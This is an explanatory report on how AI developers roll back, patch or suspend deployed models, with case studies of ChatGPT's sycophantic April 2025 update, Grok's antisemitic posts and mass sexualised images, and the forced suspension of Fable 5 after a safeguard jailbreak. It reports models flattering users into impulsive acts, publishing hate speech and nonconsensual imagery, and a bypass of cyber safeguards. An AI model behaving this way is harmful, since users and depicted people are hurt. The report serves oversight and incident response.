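# Speed and accuracy in correcting harmful AI behaviour: rollbacks, classifier patches and urgent policy changes

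## What can a company change when a deployed model misbehaves?

Correcting a deployed AI model means changing, restricting or withdrawing it after release because it has done harm or seems about to. A model is deployed once people outside the company can use it, either in the company's own app or through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Tests before release catch many faults but not all. A chatbot may flatter people into bad decisions or help someone plan an attack, and the company may first hear of it from users or the press. It can then act at once on little evidence or wait until its engineers understand the fault, and either choice can be wrong.

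Restrictions are fairly common. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the responses reported in news articles for 6,893 entries from three AI incident databases. Depending on the database, 19.5 to 25.2 per cent of the entries mentioned restricting or withdrawing a system. The entries cover all kinds of AI, including facial recognition and chatbots. Each is based on a single article, so the count misses most retraining, engineering fixes and other work inside companies.

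### What stands between a user and a model

A user's message to a chatbot passes through several layers of software before an answer comes back, and the company can change some of those layers much faster than others.

The model itself is a set of weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how it responds to a given text. The developer has to train the model again to change its behaviour at this level. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. It trains the model further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely, then runs several kinds of test, including a trial on a small number of users. This process usually takes weeks. Restoring an older set of weights, one form of rollback, is much faster. OpenAI took about 24 hours to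 return ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

A company can change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that in the apps for Claude, the company's family of models, this text supplies up-to-date information and encourages habits such as factual, objective discussion. An engineer can edit it in minutes without retraining the model, but the edit affects only the products that use that prompt. Anthropic's changes to its app prompt do not apply to the API, so an edit can fix a fault in the company's own app and leave it in place in other firms' products built on the same model.

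Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block or reroute those they score as harmful. When one fires on a request to Fable 5, a Claude model for general use, the request goes to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. A company can quickly change the score at which an existing classifier fires. Training a new classifier takes longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company took just under three weeks to build one against a single jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a more careful revision that took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught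 the dangerous material.

A company can also switch off or adjust the features, tools and settings around the model, such as web search, memory of past conversations, the ability to run code, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. This can be done in minutes or hours if the controls already exist.

The last layer is account rules, which determine who may use which model and for what. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 offers the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but only to organisations that have passed one of the company's verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. A company can close one account in minutes, but it may be unable to sort all its users by a new criterion at short notice. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real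 time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### Five classes of correction

The standard list of options comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It sorts the options by what they limit.

| Class | What the developer limits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who has access | Blocking an account or a group; admitting only customers on an approved list |
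| Frequency | How much anyone can do | Caps on prompts per hour, on the model's calls to other software, or on the number of users or applications |
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Filtering its outputs; shortening the text it can take in at once; stopping customers from training it further; limiting how far it acts on its own |
| Uses | What people may do with it | Banning high-stakes applications; offering a narrower version; cutting off web browsing and other tools |
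| Shutdown | Whether it runs at all | Withdrawing it from the market; cutting the power; destroying it; barring re-release until an independent review |

A developer can combine these. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour, and people then use the model to run automated agents that destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old cap for everybody except an approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. In a second scenario, attackers could break into the approved accounts, so an approved list would not help and the company takes the model off the market. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper from the same group, repeats the five classes and treats them as a spectrum.

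The list does not cover two of the most common fixes well. It has no entry for editing the system prompt, though that could count as a limit on capabilities. Rollback appears mainly as something to offer customers while the newer model is unavailable. This is probably because the list was written with catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping to design a pathogen, more than problems like a chatbot's manner going wrong after an update.

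All of these corrections depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights are public, because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Anyone who has downloaded such a model can run it without the system prompt, the classifiers or the account rules, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Stolen weights raise the same problem. Copies hosted by a partner company raise it to a lesser degree, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that oblige the partner to comply with the developer's corrections.

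### Containment and remedy

The procedure around the five classes has four stages (prepare, monitor, execute and recover) and follows a 2012 handbook on computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2025) has since replaced that handbook. For the execute stage, the 2023 paper distinguishes containment, which limits the harm before anyone knows the cause, from a remedy, which removes the cause and so has to wait for a diagnosis.

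If a user is working with a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the company can close the account, which contains the incident unless the user has already shared the design. Even then, restricting the model to approved users may prevent another incident. The remedy is to retrain the model so that it no longer produces such designs, then test whether the fix holds and whether it has broken anything else.

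Software engineers learned to mitigate first and diagnose later before AI companies needed to. In the essay *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020), a Google engineer, argues that a team should judge itself more by its "time to mitigate" than by its "time to fix". Diagnosis is hard to speed up, since a problem that was easy to find would probably not have reached users. A general-purpose mitigation prepared in advance works without a diagnosis. For example, rolling back an update stops a problem that began with it, whichever part of the update was to blame. But the underlying cause remains in how the company works, so the next update may bring the problem back.

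Even containment requires some diagnosis. Mace describes an engineer who moves traffic off a failing server after a faulty release, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next server receives that release. An AI company can make a similar mistake by rolling back the wrong part of its system. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a default setting, a bug in the handling of idle sessions and a line in the system prompt. The service that runs the underlying model was unaffected, so restoring older weights would not have fixed any of the three faults.

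### The four times in an incident

An incident lasts as long as it takes to detect the fault, decide what to do, carry out the decision and restore normal service. People tend to ask companies how quickly they can carry out the decision ("how fast can you switch it off?"), which is often the shortest stage.

The Claude Code faults caused no physical harm, but Anthropic dated them unusually well. On March 4 the company lowered the amount of reasoning the tool did by default, to cut long delays. Users soon said that it felt less intelligent. The company first made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default, and on April 7 the company restored the old one. Changing a default is quick, so the company spent nearly all of those 34 days noticing the complaints and deciding what to do. It introduced the bug on March 26 and fixed it on April 10. Diagnosis took more than a week,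 partly because two unrelated experiments hid the fault from the company's own testers. The prompt instruction to keep answers short lasted four days. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, and staff removed it after a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure. Each change affected different users at different times, and at first the reports were hard to tell from ordinary complaints.

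Some failures do damage too quickly for people to meet and decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2012 software fault that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For such cases they recommend automatic triggers, which cut decision time to almost nothing. They would also let a filter block dangerous instructions without human approval, since the damage is done once the text reaches the user.

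Restoring service can take the longest. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 took effect on the day of the government's order, and Anthropic reopened the model nineteen days later, on July 1. A developer that has withdrawn a model needs evidence that the repair works before it restores access, and collecting that evidence takes longer than withdrawing the model.

### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier makes a false positive when it treats a harmless request as harmful, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked because it judged that a single missed case might be catastrophic, though it knew that most of the people asking had legitimate reasons. A classifier's safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that its developers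 deliberately set it to block.

A company can make the same two errors with a whole model, by withdrawing one that was doing no unusual harm or by leaving one running that was. A needless withdrawal first harms the people who relied on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' own products and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. That danger grows with a model's age, as more people build on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many people had built anything on either. The company also loses revenue and damages its reputation, and it may lose customers to a less careful competitor. After repeated false alarms, the staff who watch the alerts learn to dismiss them.

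When a company fails to act on a real danger, the harm falls first on other people, who may never have used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The company suffers later, through lawsuits or lost trust, and only if somebody traces the harm back to the model. A shutdown, however, reduces its revenue immediately. This difference probably affects decisions, and according to the 2023 paper, it is likely to push companies towards setting the bar for intervention too high.

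Both errors also do more harm the longer they last. For example, a developer might release an update on Monday to a chatbot that holds two million conversations a day. By Tuesday evening, staff might have found four transcripts in which the chatbot seems to approve of a user's plan to hurt themselves. The previous version may have produced a few of these too, but nobody has counted. If the update is at fault and adds one such answer in every 100,000 conversations, 20 more people a day would receive encouragement instead of help, or 140 over a proper investigation lasting a week.

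Now suppose that the update did not cause the harm and the developer switches the chatbot off on Tuesday night. Each day it stays off prevents two million conversations, including some with people in distress whom the chatbot would have pointed to a helpline. Some users will move to another product, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and stay there. A rollback instead of a suspension would make this mistake far less harmful, since everybody keeps a working chatbot and loses only what the update improved. After either measure, however, the update produces no more transcripts, so user reports cannot show that it was harmless. Somebody has to test the withdrawn version deliberately, or it will stay out of use because of a false alarm.

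## How fast have companies acted, and what did delay cost?

Companies rarely publish enough dates for outsiders to work out how long each stage of a response took, but three incidents are documented well enough to try. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI took its first corrective step about three days after the release began. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for 16 hours before its maker paused it. Around New Year 2026 Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, and eleven days passed before the first restriction.

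### ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings can favour flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version was sycophantic. It not only praised users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

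OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before release. Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. The tests it did have showed good results, as did an A/B test on a small number of users, so OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns.

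The A/B test results were weak evidence about whether the model flattered people, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings and stated preferences. Signals of that kind had probably caused the problem, and a model that flatters people should do well on them.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

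The prompt change was crude because it did not change the training that had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI says the change was meant to remove much of the harm quickly, but has not published a measurement of how much it removed. It probably helped most by giving engineers time to do the rollback carefully while a partial fix was in place. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice published just after the rollback, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each of them used it only once a week, that is an average of about three million people an hour, or more than 70 million during a 24-hour rollback. Most were presumably asking about things where flattery does little damage. Nobody has published a count of the conversations where flattery was harmful, so the harm done by an hour's delay in this incident is unknown.

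OpenAI's new version reached all users in about two days, and staff needed two more to be confident that it was faulty. If OpenAI had held the update at 5 per cent of users over the weekend, the same delay would have exposed a twentieth as many people. But the A/B test had already given the model to a small group without revealing the fault. A staged rollout, which widens a release only if nothing goes wrong, would have helped only if someone had been checking for flattery.

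OpenAI acted before it fully understood the cause. In its first notice, it blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on May 2, it described the combination of changes and still called this an early assessment. It had already restored the older version by then, so it could take the time it needed to diagnose the problem.

OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when nobody can measure them well and the A/B results are good. Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April release. The rule will presumably also delay some harmless updates because a tester disliked the tone, but that is a fairly minor mistake when the old version is still running. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try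 some updates first on volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can tag it in a post and get a public reply. On July 8, 2025, the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. It also named an X user as the woman in a video and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and no sign that the X user's account belonged to the woman in it.

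xAI later published a timeline, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, engineers changed code that feeds into Grok's account. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. The change was live for 16 hours, which puts the pause at about 3 p.m. on July 8. Grok stopped giving text answers and for a while produced only images, then stopped producing those too. That night the account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. The company explained the cause late on Friday, July 11, four days after the change.

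Much of the 16 hours fell overnight, when few of the people who could have noticed were at work. If staff first saw the replies at 8 a.m., which is only a guess, they took nine hours to detect the fault and seven more to decide on the pause and carry it out. xAI found the cause through ablations, in which engineers remove parts of the instructions and see whether the behaviour changes. The company has not made clear how much of that work it did before the pause.

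There are reasons to doubt xAI's explanation. The company blamed "deprecated code", old code that should no longer have been in use, for adding outdated instructions back into the system. One of these told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. But NPR traced the behaviour to a deliberate update the weekend before, which told Grok in its system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on Tuesday, but it is not among the three lines the company blamed. Musk gave yet another explanation on July 9, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, although some of the Nazi references came without such prompting.

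If the weekend instruction contributed, the fault had been in the system for about two days and a deliberate decision was partly responsible. The timing partly supports xAI's version, because the outburst came on Tuesday, after the code change, and not on Sunday or Monday. But the instruction and the code change may well have worked together. xAI removed the instruction the same day it paused the replies, so Grok's recovery cannot show which change mattered, and outsiders cannot repeat the ablations.

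A code error calls for better code testing, while a bad instruction calls for reviewing changes to the prompt. xAI had already had trouble with the prompt in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an unauthorised edit.

### Grok's image editing, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok's account on X could create and edit pictures. During December 2025, users increasingly asked it to undress people in photographs, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Musk then announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click, and use rose sharply on December 29. Two days later he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson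 (2026), counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The account posted them on X, usually in reply to somebody else's post.

Outsiders noticed the problem almost at once. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that on December 31 Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. Musk responded the next day that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain what it was doing to protect British users. On January 6 X's head of product announced the highest engagement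 in the company's history and did not mention the images.

X first acted on January 9, the day of Ofcom's deadline, by limiting image generation to paying users. (Conger and colleagues date this to January 8.) Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on Monday. On January 14, X announced that users, including paying ones, could no longer use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the company also stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

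Restricting access to paying users reduced the number of images but did not stop them. Verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before January 9, and AI Forensics found that they made virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by about three quarters. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction", since anyone willing to pay could continue.

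The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from around half in the group's late-December sample to below 10 per cent by January 13 and 14. X may have begun filtering requests before it announced the wider block.

Reporters and researchers soon found gaps in the new limits. Conger and colleagues wrote on January 22 that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in one sample were still on X on January 15, and that some images could still be opened at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

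Some gaps lasted much longer. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised pictures when users said that the people in them had not consented. In September 2026 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

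### What one hour meant

Of the three incidents, only the image incident has an estimate of harm per hour. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The centre drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X from December 29 through January 8. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65 per cent) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million. Using AI and manual checks, researchers found that 101 of those 12,995 images (0.5 per cent of the sample) appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

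The eleven days contain 264 hours, so the averages are:

| Length of delay | Sexualised images | Of which appearing to show children |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 190 | 1 or 2 |
| One hour | 11,400 | 88 |
| One day | 273,000 | 2,100 |
| Four days (January 5 to 8) | 1.1 million | 8,500 |

The last row covers the days after Ofcom contacted X, when the company certainly knew of the problem. If X had switched off image generation from the start of January 5 until the paid limit took effect, it would have prevented roughly the number of images shown in that row.

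The centre produced these figures without looking at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented, how many pictures were already sexualised, or how many images Grok had made from text alone. Its definition of "sexualised" includes people in swimwear, so it covers some fairly ordinary pictures. The tool scored 95 per cent on F1, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

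In other ways, the count is too low. It includes only images that Grok posted on X, not those people made in the app or on the website. The hourly figure of 11,400 is also an average over the whole period, and most of the images came after December 31, so the rate in early January was probably higher.

Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure. They examined 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women, which is about 8,300 an hour over nine days. They meant the estimate to be conservative, and it excludes men and children. The two estimates are close enough that the true rate was probably on the order of ten thousand images an hour.

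### Eleven months later

No major regulator has yet decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom opened an investigation within a week of its first contact with X, and it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom (2026) announced on February 3 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through search, and a private exchange with a chatbot involves neither. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation on the day of Ofcom's announcement.

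Later in February Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok using test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), lists the case as open, with no findings so far and another update due before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and had not concluded it by December 3. That day, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called the investigation a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services, but none of the three annual reports X had published under the Act assessed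 Grok.

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reported the company's reply that users had worked hard to get around its safeguards and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. That reply is hard to reconcile with the record from January. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, and the wider block came two weeks after Musk's own bikini picture.

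Informal pressure seems to have worked faster than any of these proceedings. X introduced the paid limit on the day Ofcom's deadline ran out, and the wider block within days of the first national bans. X has not said what prompted either decision, so the timing is only suggestive.

### Where the time went

| Incident | Detecting | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | About three days from the start of the release | Less than a day | Prompt change the same night; rollback about 24 hours |
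| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Overnight | Some hours at most | The same afternoon |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Two days for outsiders; a week at most for X | At least four days to the paid limit and nine to the wider block | Not published |

OpenAI lost most of its time detecting the fault, and it could have avoided the incident by giving its testers' doubts more weight before the launch. Once staff were sure, they acted the same day. The July incident with Grok was also partly due to slow detection, and an automatic check on Grok's replies might have caught it during the night. Neither company lost much time carrying out its first corrective step.

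The January incident was different because X knew about the problem and left the feature on. Building a filter that refused to undress people but still allowed ordinary edits probably took time, which may explain why the wider block arrived only on January 14. But the company could presumably have turned off image generation in the meantime, since it had stopped Grok from posting both text and images within a day in July 2025. A company can act the same day when a government leaves it no choice, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5.

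Short staffing may have slowed the decision. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. More seriously, the states suing SpaceX allege that the company kept the safeguards weak to attract users. No court has ruled on that claim.

Switching the feature off would also have denied users some 6,100 harmless pictures an hour, since about 35 per cent of the images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were not sexualised. But those users could have made their pictures elsewhere or waited a few days. Even if only one in ten of the sexualised images lacked the subject's consent, which is probably far too low given how people were using the account, the feature would still have produced more than 1,100 non-consensual images in each hour of delay, many of them posted publicly under the victim's own photograph.

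## What happened when a model was withdrawn before the evidence was tested?

X left a harmful feature running for days after learning of the problem, whereas the risk with Claude Fable 5 was acting too soon. In June 2026 the US government forced the model offline about a day after senior officials heard of a fault in its safeguards, and the two sides never agreed on how serious the fault was.

### From launch to shutdown

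Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software. When Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model in April, it called such hacking abilities too dangerous for the general public.

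Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company told the government about the launch several times and that officials did not object. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites another person close to the company who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

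But some officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls.

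That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

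The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Rozenshtein's legal analysis, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

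### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Sacks said that Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Officials also told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

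Anthropic said on June 12 that it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws. People already knew of these flaws, and other public models could find them without a bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts of the refusal may be partly right. Anthropic kept the models running until the letter arrived and argued that the bypass was narrow, which an official could fairly describe as refusing. But the company could not have built a reliable fix in 90 minutes, since the replacement classifier took almost three weeks. It could therefore meet a demand to fix or withdraw the model that afternoon only by withdrawing it.

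The two sides also judged the danger differently. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, any hole in the safeguards of such a capable model is alarming, because one bypass suggests there may be worse ones. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had actually released. The company expects that every model can be jailbroken in some way, and warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

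Citing one person familiar with the matter, Albergotti reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) that officials also issued the order partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Nolan, summarising the same report, made the more specific claim that the group used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House did not raise Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

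The letter fits this concern better than it fits the jailbreak. Dawn's report, based on a copy that Reuters saw, says the stated fear was that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the model. According to Gizmodo, the letter did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning.

### Which claims did anyone else check?

Almost everyone who described the fault had an interest in how the dispute ended. The main independent government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

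| Claim | Who made it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass worked | Amazon | Anthropic accepts that it did; a White House official says the NSA verified Amazon's findings |
| It opened the model's full hacking abilities | Administration officials | No published test; Anthropic denies it |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic | No published outside test of the same cases |
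| Fable 5's original safeguards were very strong | Anthropic | CAISI tested them and agreed, according to Anthropic |
| A China-linked group had access | Unnamed sources | No published evidence |
| Anthropic refused to fix the fault | Sacks and other officials | People close to Anthropic deny it |

The claim that the NSA confirmed the findings comes from We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that drew on Politico's reporting. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also cites Politico as reporting that officials felt they had "proof". If the NSA did confirm them, the order rested on more than a phone call from an investor. But confirming that a bypass works does not show how dangerous it is. That requires comparing Fable 5's answers with what an attacker could already get elsewhere, and the officials quoted did not say that the NSA had done so.

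Anthropic made that comparison and later published it, reporting that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable models, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is more believable than a general assurance because it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the original cases and could have shown the claim to be false.

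Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists did not think the original protections had collapsed. This helps Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter, because the account is Anthropic's own, from an announcement on the day the controls ended, and strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

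Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had done the kind of work defenders need. She is an expert, but Anthropic had given her the report.

### Eighteen days of controls

Talks began at once. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck on Saturday, June 13, according to Quartz (2026). Technical staff flew to Washington and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build.

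Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had compared Fable 5 with other public models. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix any problems, and what would have to happen for the controls to end. They requested answers by June 26.

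On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online for everyone on July 1. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's assessment, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), refers to these terms.

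The government did not concede that it had been wrong. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick saying that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. This wording leaves open whether the risk was real on June 12 and the repair removed it, or the risk was small all along.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said this kind of letter did not need such a review. His answers do not establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's findings before the letter went out.

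Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to issue the order. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American servers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that a White House executive order issued in early June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

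### What the suspension cost

There is no good estimate of what users lost. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but that is probably closer to the number who could use it than the number who did. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few firms can have built much on it, and those that had could fall back on Opus 4.8.

Some customers still had urgent work to do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that software set to adopt the newest model automatically might stop working. It advised them to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could call either model, and to find out which foreign employees used them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it was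 withdrawn. Park (2026), in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, reported that South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when they lost access to Mythos.

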